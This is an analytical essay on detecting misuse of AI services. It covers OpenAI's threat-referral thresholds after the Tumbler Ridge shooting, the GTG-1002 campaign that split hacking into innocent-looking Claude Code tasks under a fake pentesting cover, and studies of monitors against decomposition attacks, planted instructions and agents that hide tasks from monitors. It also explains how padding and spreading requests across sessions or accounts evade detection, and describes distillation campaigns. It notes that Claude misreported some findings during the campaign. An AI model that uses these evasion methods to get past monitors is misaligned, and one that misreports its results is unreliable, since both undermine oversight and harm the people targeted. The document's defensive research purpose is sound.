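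In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that automated software had detected the account (O'Leary, 2026). Staff then reviewed it to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They closed the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

*The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff disagreed, with some thinking the messages, which described scenarios involving gun violence, pointed to real violence and urging the company to alert Canadian police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended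 contacting the authorities.

If those employees were right that the threat was credible, the word "imminent" in the rule may have determined the outcome. The shooting was eight months away, so a reviewer who was sure that she was dangerous could still have concluded, correctly, that no attack was imminent. A more accurate classifier would not have changed that conclusion, because the rule required an imminent threat and there may not yet have been one.

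After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. A new account has no history, so unless the company can link it to the old one, reviewers can't use what they learned before the ban to judge what the person writes next.

#### What OpenAI changed

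O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone is about to commit violence without having mentioned the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. Under these rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police. She said only that the work with the experts took place "several months ago", and Global News could not get the company to give an exact date for the changes.

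OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses. In March 2026 Solomon also asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He later said OpenAI would apply its new standards to old cases, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

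In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

#### The lawsuits

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The plaintiffs include victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district. McIntyre reports that OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US constitution's free speech protection covers conversations with chatbots.

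One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that gave psychotherapists a duty to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That may be enough to win the legal point, but the practical differences matter more for deciding what the rule should be. A therapist has met the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI must pick out a handful of dangerous people from hundreds of millions of users it has never met.

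On 3 December the judge ordered that the attacker's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had asked to keep the logs sealed, citing privacy law. The judge noted that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in them, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner is separately investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The company has asked a court in the province to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

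### Why most flags are wrong

To judge the decision fairly, we need to know how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, because a flag from eight months earlier looks like a clear warning once a shooting has happened. As with weapons requests, that number can be large even with a very good classifier.

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning violence. Its classifier flags 99% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 accounts correctly and about 100,000 incorrectly, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

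The general formula is

share of flags that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)),

where r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, meaning the share of all accounts that belong to planners. When b is tiny, the answer is close to b × r/f. Here r/f is 990, so a flag raises the chance that an account belongs to a planner from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The flag carries a lot of information, and yet the person behind the account is almost certainly harmless. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

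Accuracy figures can hide this problem. The Raines cite OpenAI's statement that its moderation software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. In the example above, the classifier classifies 99.9% of accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.9999% of them.

The example also understates how many users a per-message classifier would wrongly flag, because it counts errors by account. Such a classifier can make an error each time a harmless user sends a message. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. To flag only 0.1% of such users, it would need an error rate of about one in a million messages.

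Suicidal thoughts are far more common than plans for a mass shooting, so a self-harm flag is much more likely to be right than a flag for violence. Doing little about 377 self-harm flags is therefore harder to defend than doing little about one flag for violence.

### What account history and human review add

A service can treat the flag as a reason to look further, starting with the rest of the account. A crime writer's account might contain chapters, edits and questions about publishers, while another person's might show a grievance against a real school. Several messages can also be strong evidence together even if each is weak evidence alone.

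A human reviewer can then consider things the software had no category for and ask a colleague or an outside expert. The table continues the example on the assumption that each of these two further checks keeps 90% of the planners and 1% of everyone else.

| Stage | Planners remaining | Other people remaining | Chance that a remaining account belongs to a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in a million |
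| After the classifier | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After a check of account history | 89 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| After human review | 80 | 10 | 8 in 9 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but a reviewer reads much of the same text as the software. A teenager who writes convincing violent fantasies and means none of them could be wrongly flagged at every stage. The extra checks also miss 19 of the 99 planners the classifier found.

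Reviewing the 100,000 or so flagged accounts is manageable. At ten minutes each, it would take about nine full-time reviewers a year. At two hours each, enough to read a long history properly, it would take more than 100. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford either, so the number of false flags is a weak reason for not reading the flagged accounts, though a much better reason for not reporting them all to the police.

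### A threshold for each response

How sure a service needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose p is the probability that a person is dangerous, H is the harm that acting would prevent if they are, and C is the harm that acting would do if they aren't. Acting does more good than harm on average when

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

Showing a helpline number does almost no harm to someone who doesn't need it, so a weak flag is enough. Having an employee read private messages is more intrusive and needs better evidence. A police visit can frighten an innocent family and sometimes causes serious harm.

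A single threshold for "serious" messages doesn't make much sense. In the Raine case, if the allegations are right, flagged messages passed the threshold for suggesting help many times but never led to anything stronger. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had at least two thresholds, one for a ban and a much higher one for a referral. It could have set others between them, such as one for asking an outside specialist to assess the account.

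In the formula, H is only the harm that a report would actually prevent. This weakens the case for telling the police about almost everyone, even though a mass shooting is so terrible that a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing one might seem to justify a visit. If the police received 100,000 reports, they would have the same trouble finding the 99 planners that the company had, with less information about each person. Every extra false report would make the true ones less useful. It is also uncertain what the police would have done in June 2025 with a report about a teenager who, in OpenAI's view, had no imminent plan.

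### The privacy case against wider referral

After the shooting, some Canadians called for a legal duty to report. In an essay published by CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, Giansante points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and that health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. AI companies set their own reporting thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong. She argues that without enforceable rules, their incentives will favour doing nothing.

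In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) opposes a wider duty to report, arguing that it would undermine privacy and expand surveillance by companies. He argues that Canada should instead require companies to be open about their safety policies and follow consistent standards. OpenAI's rule at the time required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". That is a high threshold, but many more people could be reported under a lower one.

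The base-rate calculation supports much of this. A company that could be punished for missing a dangerous user, but not for reporting a harmless one, would have a strong incentive to report too many. People also tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. If they believed that sharing dark thoughts could bring the police, some would stop doing so, including people whom a chatbot might have persuaded to get help. The company would also lose those warning signs. The number of people who would stop is unknown, so it is hard to say how much a wider duty to report would reduce safety.

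The demand that companies catch banned users who return creates a similar conflict. To link a new account to a banned one, a company has to keep identifying details about the people it has banned and compare them with those of everyone who signs up. Strictly prohibiting this tracking would protect the privacy of millions of ordinary users, but it would also have made the second Tumbler Ridge account harder to find.

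The privacy objection is strongest against reporting flags automatically, because nearly all the reports would be about harmless people. It is weaker against reporting the few accounts that worry trained reviewers who have read the history. The main problem there is that a company with an interest in the outcome decides alone. Giansante writes that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone contacts the police. Outsiders would then see private messages, but only in cases the company's own checks had already identified as worrying. Publishing how many accounts a company reviews and refers, and how many referrals prove mistaken, would intrude much less. It would also let lawmakers replace the invented numbers in the table with real ones.

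## A hacking campaign split into harmless-looking requests

In the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases, software reportedly detected worrying messages. Someone who expects a filter can try to evade it by splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. Researchers call this decomposition. Glukhov and colleagues raised it as an objection to filters in 2023, alongside their undecidability result, and a group of hackers used it on Claude in 2025.

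### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers broke into a handful of them.

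People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking into it. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

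The hackers built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents had no information about the wider purpose. The hackers also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests.

Anthropic says only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", without specifying which signal exposed the hackers. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building early detection systems for autonomous attacks, so it evidently thought that both narrow and wide monitoring could have worked better.

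Outside experts complained that they could check very little of this. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher based in Britain, objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the network addresses an attacker used, that let other organisations check whether they were attacked too. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who made the same complaint and added that defenders got no hint of how Anthropic had identified the group.

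Anthropic didn't publish any of the hackers' prompts, so nobody outside the company can judge how innocent the requests looked. Anthropic has some interest in describing them as hard to recognise, because its safeguards missed the attack for a while.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) maps the activity of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, about the same number as many attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk, so a list of its individual steps would have made the campaign look fairly ordinary. Anthropic still gave it the maximum risk score because its system could chain the steps together with little human help. By September 2026, this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, according to Anthropic's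 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

### What an authorised tester would also ask

Many organisations hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems and then explain how they did it. In the paired-case test, this work is the obvious harmless counterpart to most of the campaign. The table applies the test to the main steps.

| Step in the campaign | Would an authorised tester ask for it? | What could distinguish the two |
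|---|---|---|
| Mapping the target's systems | Yes, often in the same words | Whether the owner agreed |
| Finding a weakness and showing that it works | Yes | Whether the owner agreed |
| Trying passwords found inside the network | Often, if the contract allows it | The limits in the contract |
| Copying large amounts of private data | Rarely, since a small sample proves access | How much leaves, and where it goes |
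| Sorting the data by intelligence value | Hardly ever | The request itself, if worded plainly |
| Writing up the results | Yes, because the client pays for a report | Who receives it |

The tool calls wouldn't help much either, because the hackers relied mostly on standard open-source testing tools. An honest tester would write the same cover story, so a classifier should give it little weight. The requests to copy and sort private data look more suspicious, but by then the hackers had already broken in. They could also have asked for the documents to be sorted by topic, which is ordinary office work.

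A program that read the whole attack would still have trouble telling it from a large authorised exercise, which can involve much the same steps. The requests don't show whether the target agreed to the test, so a service can only find out by asking for proof. It could require security firms to verify who they are and which systems they may test, much as Anthropic now verifies biologists. The speed of the requests shows that a machine was sending them, but an honest firm's AI agents would work just as fast. Activity against about 30 organisations in several countries, including some government agencies, is better evidence of an attack, but no single task would reveal it.

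Anthropic may have been able to see some of the wider plan. The company says Claude divided up the attacks as well as carrying out the pieces. If so, at least one Claude conversation probably contained much more of the plan than the others. When an attacker spreads a goal over several agents, Pramod and colleagues recommend watching the conversation that coordinates them, because a monitor that reads each agent's work separately can miss the overall goal, just as one that reads single messages can.

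### Testing monitors on split-up goals

Campaigns like this one don't come with a matching set of harmless cases, so researchers have to build their own. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) split harmful tasks for AI agents into series of innocent-looking requests. As a defence, they used a sequential monitor, which rereads all the user's requests each time a new one arrives and estimates the chance that they serve a harmful goal. If the estimate is high enough, the monitor stops the conversation. They tried ten models as monitors and found that a small one with a well-designed prompt could beat larger reasoning models and cost much less to run.

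Chen and colleagues counted a flag as correct if it came no later than the request that made the harmful goal achievable. So a monitor could get full credit for flagging a harmful conversation at the first request, before there was any good reason to. Pramod and colleagues wanted to know whether monitors also flag at the right time.

The researchers started with Chen and colleagues' 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests. Each harmful series had three to thirteen requests. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and tool calls and simulated the tools' results, so no real system was involved. The researchers also made 582 versions with harmless requests mixed in and 1,644 in which the agent eventually refuses. The 2,828 prompt injection runs from the first section, which contain planted instructions, brought the total to about 6,200.

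The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Most were language models that read part of a run and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A run was flagged if any of its scores reached the threshold, and they allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. The table compares three monitors, all using Gemma 4. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up goals: harmful runs caught | Split-up goals: AUC | Planted instructions: harmful runs caught | Planted instructions: AUC |
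|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, judging its action | 78% | 0.90 | 82% | 0.92 |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 0.95 | 99.7% | 0.99 |
| The whole conversation, judging the overall intention | 96% | 0.96 | No usable threshold | 0.52 |

### Why single messages did so well

A monitor that reads one message at a time caught 78% of the harmful runs, though common descriptions of decomposition imply it should have caught almost nothing. One reason is that it read the agent's messages rather than the user's. Splitting a goal can make every request look harmless, but the agent still has to do the harmful thing at some point. In the phishing run from the first section, the agent eventually logs in to a company's systems with passwords that employees were tricked into sending. A message describing that action can look bad even without context.

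The monitor also had many chances to catch each harmful run, because these runs averaged about 36 messages and a single high score was enough. The 78% is therefore the share of runs with at least one bad-looking message, and the share of individual messages that looked bad could be much smaller. A service that runs a per-message classifier on an agent benefits from these repeated chances without storing any history, provided it can stop the agent at the first flag.

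This result may overstate how well the single-message monitor works. Gemma 4 knew the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's messages, so it may have mentioned the purpose more openly than a deceived agent would. The researchers rewrote 50 runs without telling Gemma 4 the goal and found almost no change in detection, but they tested this with the monitor that judges the intention of a whole conversation. Most of that monitor's first flags were on the user's requests, which hadn't changed, so the check is weak evidence about how a monitor that reads only the agent's messages would perform with a deceived agent.

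Reading the whole conversation still helped. The monitor that read it all and judged the agent's action missed 6% of the harmful runs, while the single-message monitor missed 22%. Reading more of the conversation also generally helped when the researchers repeated the comparison with eight other models as monitors. Mixing in harmless requests lowered the detection rate by only one to five percentage points. But the researchers added at most one harmless request between two harmful ones, and a patient attacker could add hundreds.

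### Asking the monitor the right question

The two whole-conversation monitors in the table read almost the same text, but one rated how malicious the agent's current action was and the other rated how malicious the tasks were as a whole. They caught nearly the same number of runs with split-up goals, but the second monitor did little better than guessing on planted instructions.

As the first section explained, the planted text was the same in the harmful and harmless runs, and only the agent's response differed. A monitor asked about the overall intention gave 63% of the harmless runs the highest possible score, so any threshold that flagged harmful runs would flag these too. The monitor could detect the malicious intent behind the planted instructions, but its scores were a poor guide to whether the agent had obeyed them, which is what an operator needs to know before stopping the agent's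 work.

The same problem appears in runs where the agent refused to take the first harmful action. The intention monitor still flagged about 95% of these runs. It gave the refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because a refusal that mentions fraud confirms that the user wanted fraud. These flags would help a team looking for malicious users, but they are false alarms for a program meant to stop harmful actions. The monitor that judged actions didn't flag the refusals, but it had already flagged 47% of these runs before the agent refused.

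In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) ran something very close to a paired-case test. They compared runs whose messages and final action were identical, character for character. The only difference was that one version omitted part of the description of the tool the agent called, which made the same call unsafe. Three guard models, classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe, did no better than chance at telling the safe runs from the unsafe ones.

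Jiao and Anderson found that the guards missed a signal present in their own internal activations, where a simple linear readout ranked the unsafe version higher in up to 94% of pairs. A classifier that didn't receive the tool descriptions would not have had this signal. A probe trained on activations averaged 80.7 out of 100 on kinds of test it had already seen, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. On tests left out of its training, the probe scored 62.6 and the guard 61.1, so the method doesn't yet solve the problem for unfamiliar attacks.

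### Flagging at the right time

Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" for each harmful run. It opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the final goal. In the phishing run, the window opens when the agent decides to send the email. Drafting the email doesn't count as harmful because the agent might never send it. The median window for split-up goals is 10 messages long.

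The monitor that read single messages raised its first flag inside the window in only 33% of the harmful runs. The whole-conversation monitor that judged actions did so in 43%, and the best monitor, which picked out suspicious quotations and then judged them, did so in 50%. Most of the first flags outside the window came too early, and very few came too late.

Flagging early is often only a minor failure. The researchers examined 21 early flags closely and found that 18 were on preparations, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for someone's login details. Many operators would want to know about such preparations. Two more flags were on actions that were already harmful, and only one had no good reason. Counting flags up to four messages before the window raises the figures to 48% for the single-message monitor and 58% for the whole-conversation monitor.

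The 43% is also less reliable than the 33%. The researchers chose each monitor's best threshold using the same harmless runs on which they measured its false alarms. When they set the threshold on a separate group of runs, the single-message monitor stayed at 33% but the whole-conversation monitor fell to 21%. Over 500 random choices of that group, the averages were 33% and 26%. Seeing the whole conversation reliably helps a monitor notice that something is wrong, but this experiment gives no good reason to think it improves the timing.

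### From the benchmark to a real service

A false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for most services. If 100 of a million runs were harmful, the whole-conversation monitor would catch about 94 of them but also flag 100,000 harmless runs. Anthropic's weapons classifiers flag about 0.05% of exchanges, a rate 200 times lower. Pramod and colleagues also tried a limit of 2%, but no threshold met it in five of the table's six combinations of monitor and attack, because some harmless runs get the highest score and no threshold can separate them from harmful runs with the same score. The single-message monitor only narrowly met the 10% limit for split-up goals. When the researchers resampled the data, it had no usable threshold about 12% of the time.

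The harmless runs were also mostly easier to recognise than the hardest cases a real service sees. They were ordinary multi-step tasks, whereas the campaign against Claude resembled authorised security testing. A monitor that works well on the benchmark could still flag most penetration testers without this showing in the 10% average.

The experiment also barely tested deliberate attempts to get past the monitors. In a small test, the researchers had a model reword runs that a monitor had caught, with up to five attempts for each. At the thresholds that met the 10% limit, the model got one of 40 split-up goals and none of 40 planted instructions past the whole-conversation monitor that judged actions. But the model could change only how the text described the agent's actions, while a real attacker could choose different actions.

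Monitors do much worse in studies where the attacker has that freedom. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench (Najt and colleagues, 2026), where half of 40 specially designed attacks got past a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor in all ten trials, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also cite Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), who had an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a software project. Showing monitors more of the history wasn't enough to catch it. The monitor that succeeded kept a record of suspicious steps and looked for connections between them. In both studies the agent itself was the attacker, which gives it more control than a person who has to deceive an honest agent.

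### Requests spread over separate conversations

Each split-up goal in the benchmark stays within one conversation, but the hackers used many conversations, and anyone can do the same by opening a new chat for each question. *Magnet* (2026) tested this on nine models with two harmful scenarios. When each request went to a new agent, the attack succeeded 37.4% of the time on average. Results varied widely, and for some models splitting the goal made little difference. Refusals caused fewer of the failures when the requests were in separate sessions. Some attacks failed because an early step went wrong and later agents lacked the information they needed.

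*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) studied an attacker who has a weak model that will answer anything and a strong model that refuses harmful questions. The weak model splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, the strong model answers those, and the weak model combines the answers. The test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that strong models could answer but weak ones usually got wrong. When GPT-5 was asked these questions directly, it refused nearly all of them and got 1.3% right. When the weak model split them up first, the attacker got 50.6% right. Lucky guesses would explain some of those correct answers, but clearly not most of the increase.

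A per-message classifier performed much worse on these prompts than on the agent's messages in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark. Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of only 0.60 on the split-up questions, and 0.76 after Brown and colleagues trained it on examples of the same attack. The gap arises partly because Llama Guard judged a single prompt, with no agent taking a harmful action, and partly because the harmless prompts were pieces of other biology questions, which made them close in subject to the attack prompts. Brown and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to detecting someone who is quietly collecting knowledge, and Pramod and colleagues' results to detecting an agent that acts.

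An AUC of 0.76 still means that single prompts contain some evidence. The cap on AUC from the first section implies a total variation distance of at least 0.31 between the harmful and harmless prompts. If a user's prompts were independent, a monitor might need about ten of them for reliable detection, up to a constant factor.

An attacker can make detection much harder by adding unrelated harmless prompts. If only one prompt in ten belongs to the attack, the distance per prompt shrinks to a tenth, and the monitor needs a hundred times as many prompts to detect the attack, or about a thousand. The attacker needs only ten times as many to finish it. So the more padding the attacker adds, the less likely a monitor that only adds up weak evidence is to detect the attack before it finishes.

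Brown and colleagues partly addressed this problem by keeping up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and having a model judge them together. A monitor that read only a user's latest prompts failed when harmless prompts displaced the suspicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the new method raised AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depended on a model able to connect the pieces. Padding the history with harmless prompts still caused many more false alarms. The method relies on a per-message classifier to choose which prompts to keep, so it will miss any piece of the attack that looks completely ordinary.

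*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a user's history for requests that could serve the same goal, even if their wording is unrelated, and judging them together. This could find some of the harmless-looking requests, but the service would have to keep and search people's private conversations. It is hard to say whether that loss of privacy is justified, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how common these attacks are. An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts, which the service would have to link, or over several companies' models, in which case no company would have a record of the whole attack.

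## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

The hackers who used Claude had to hide a goal that was harmful in itself. Companies that copy an AI model through its answers have less to hide, because each request can be ordinary and each answer harmless. They just need a large number of these exchanges to train a rival model.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distilling a competitor's model isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict it in their terms of use, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. The most direct harm is to the company whose expensive research the copier gets cheaply. Anthropic argues that copying is also a safety risk,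 because a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with weapons or hacking.

### What Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying from Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column of the table lists the signals that Anthropic says connected the accounts to each company. Request metadata is the technical information sent along with a request's text.

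| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools and computers | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
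| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

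Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together that quickly, though a single customer might.

Anthropic published none of the account data behind these findings, and it used the findings to argue for the limits on chip exports to China that it already supported. Many people online had little sympathy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns happened. Lawfare reported that OpenAI and Google also said in February that they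 had been targets, with Google citing an attack of 100,000 queries.

### The American government's advisory

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had named of copying from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government probably knew. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence of the government's knowledge.

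Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The error is a reason to be careful with the long lists of who copied what, but it doesn't disprove the campaigns.

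The agencies recommended that AI companies do three things:

- Look for suspicious accounts and networks as well as suspicious prompts. Warning signs include heavy use of a cheap subscription, and new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately.
- Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
- Share information with other AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers, since each may see only part of a campaign.

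### How much the copying explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected this in a July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on copying them. That argument is weak if a copier can redirect its traffic to a new model within a day. In private talks the same month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, though a US official told Reuters they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft.

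Independent writers also doubt that copying explains most of China's progress. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that a leading model's outputs give a student model a good start on reasoning but are far from the main reason Chinese companies have advanced. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that these companies use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. He thinks this would cost too much and improve the student too little. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, including better engineering and data.

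But the companies have good reason to want a shortcut. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined.

The number of exchanges alone isn't enough to tell how much a campaign gained, because a student model can sometimes learn a lot from a few answers. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained small open models on different amounts of maths material. One gained 9.8 percentage points on a test of school maths from 100 examples and nothing more from 900, apparently because it already had the skill and only had to learn how to set out its answers. Another, which could barely do the problems at first, gained 7.5 points from 1,000 examples and 15.9 from 10,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1% of Anthropic's total,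 but they could have provided more than 1% of the benefit.

### One coding question

A programmer asks Claude to find the bug in a function and explain the fix step by step. Someone training another model on Claude's answers sends the same request because a clear explanation is good training data. The two exchanges can be identical, and a service can't refuse both because its customers pay for these answers.

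Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. A business could easily send such a prompt. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Sometimes the same exchange serves both an ordinary user and someone copying the model. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, proxy services log their customers' requests and sell the logs as training data. A programmer may use such a service only to fix a bug, while the reseller sells the answer to someone building a rival model. In that case the message contains no sign of copying, because the copying starts after an honest exchange is over.

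Some individual requests do provide some evidence of distillation. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic has built a classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning in this way. But a teacher preparing a worked solution might ask for much the same thing, so such a request is better treated as weak evidence than as grounds for a ban.

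### How weak evidence adds up

Some invented numbers show how much difference volume makes. Statisticians compare how often copiers send a certain kind of message with how often ordinary customers do. The natural logarithm of that ratio measures the evidence for copying, in units called nats. An exchange that adds 0.01 nats is about 1.01 times as common among copiers as among customers, which is almost no evidence. But nats from independent exchanges add up, so after n exchanges

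final odds = starting odds × e^(0.01n).

The campaigns in Anthropic's February report averaged about 667 exchanges per account. Suppose each exchange adds 0.01 nats of evidence that the account belongs to a copier, and the odds start at 1 in 1,000. After 667 exchanges, the 6.67 nats multiply the odds by almost 800, which raises the probability to about 44%. If the service knows that two such accounts share an operator, it can add their evidence. The total of 13.3 nats multiplies the starting odds by more than 600,000, which raises the probability to about 99.8%.

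A per-message classifier would do very badly on the same traffic. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the average evidence in nats. The average here is 0.01 nats, so the distance is at most √0.005, or about 0.07. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of customers' exchanges could therefore catch at most about 8% of the copiers'.

The calculation assumes that the exchanges are independent and that a linked pair starts from the same odds as a single account. The first assumption is doubtful because copiers reuse templates, as does the software of many honest businesses, and the thousandth use of a template adds little evidence beyond the first. If only one exchange in ten added anything new, the probability for one account would reach just 0.2%, and it would take 20 linked accounts to raise it to 99.8%. The second assumption could be wrong in either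 direction. A linked pair deserves more initial suspicion if the accounts hide their shared owner, and less if they openly belong to a well-known hospital.

The evidence would also vary by chance. Under the usual statistical assumption for small differences, slightly more than half of the copiers' accounts would end up below even odds, compared with about one in nine linked pairs and fewer than one in a thousand linked groups of five.

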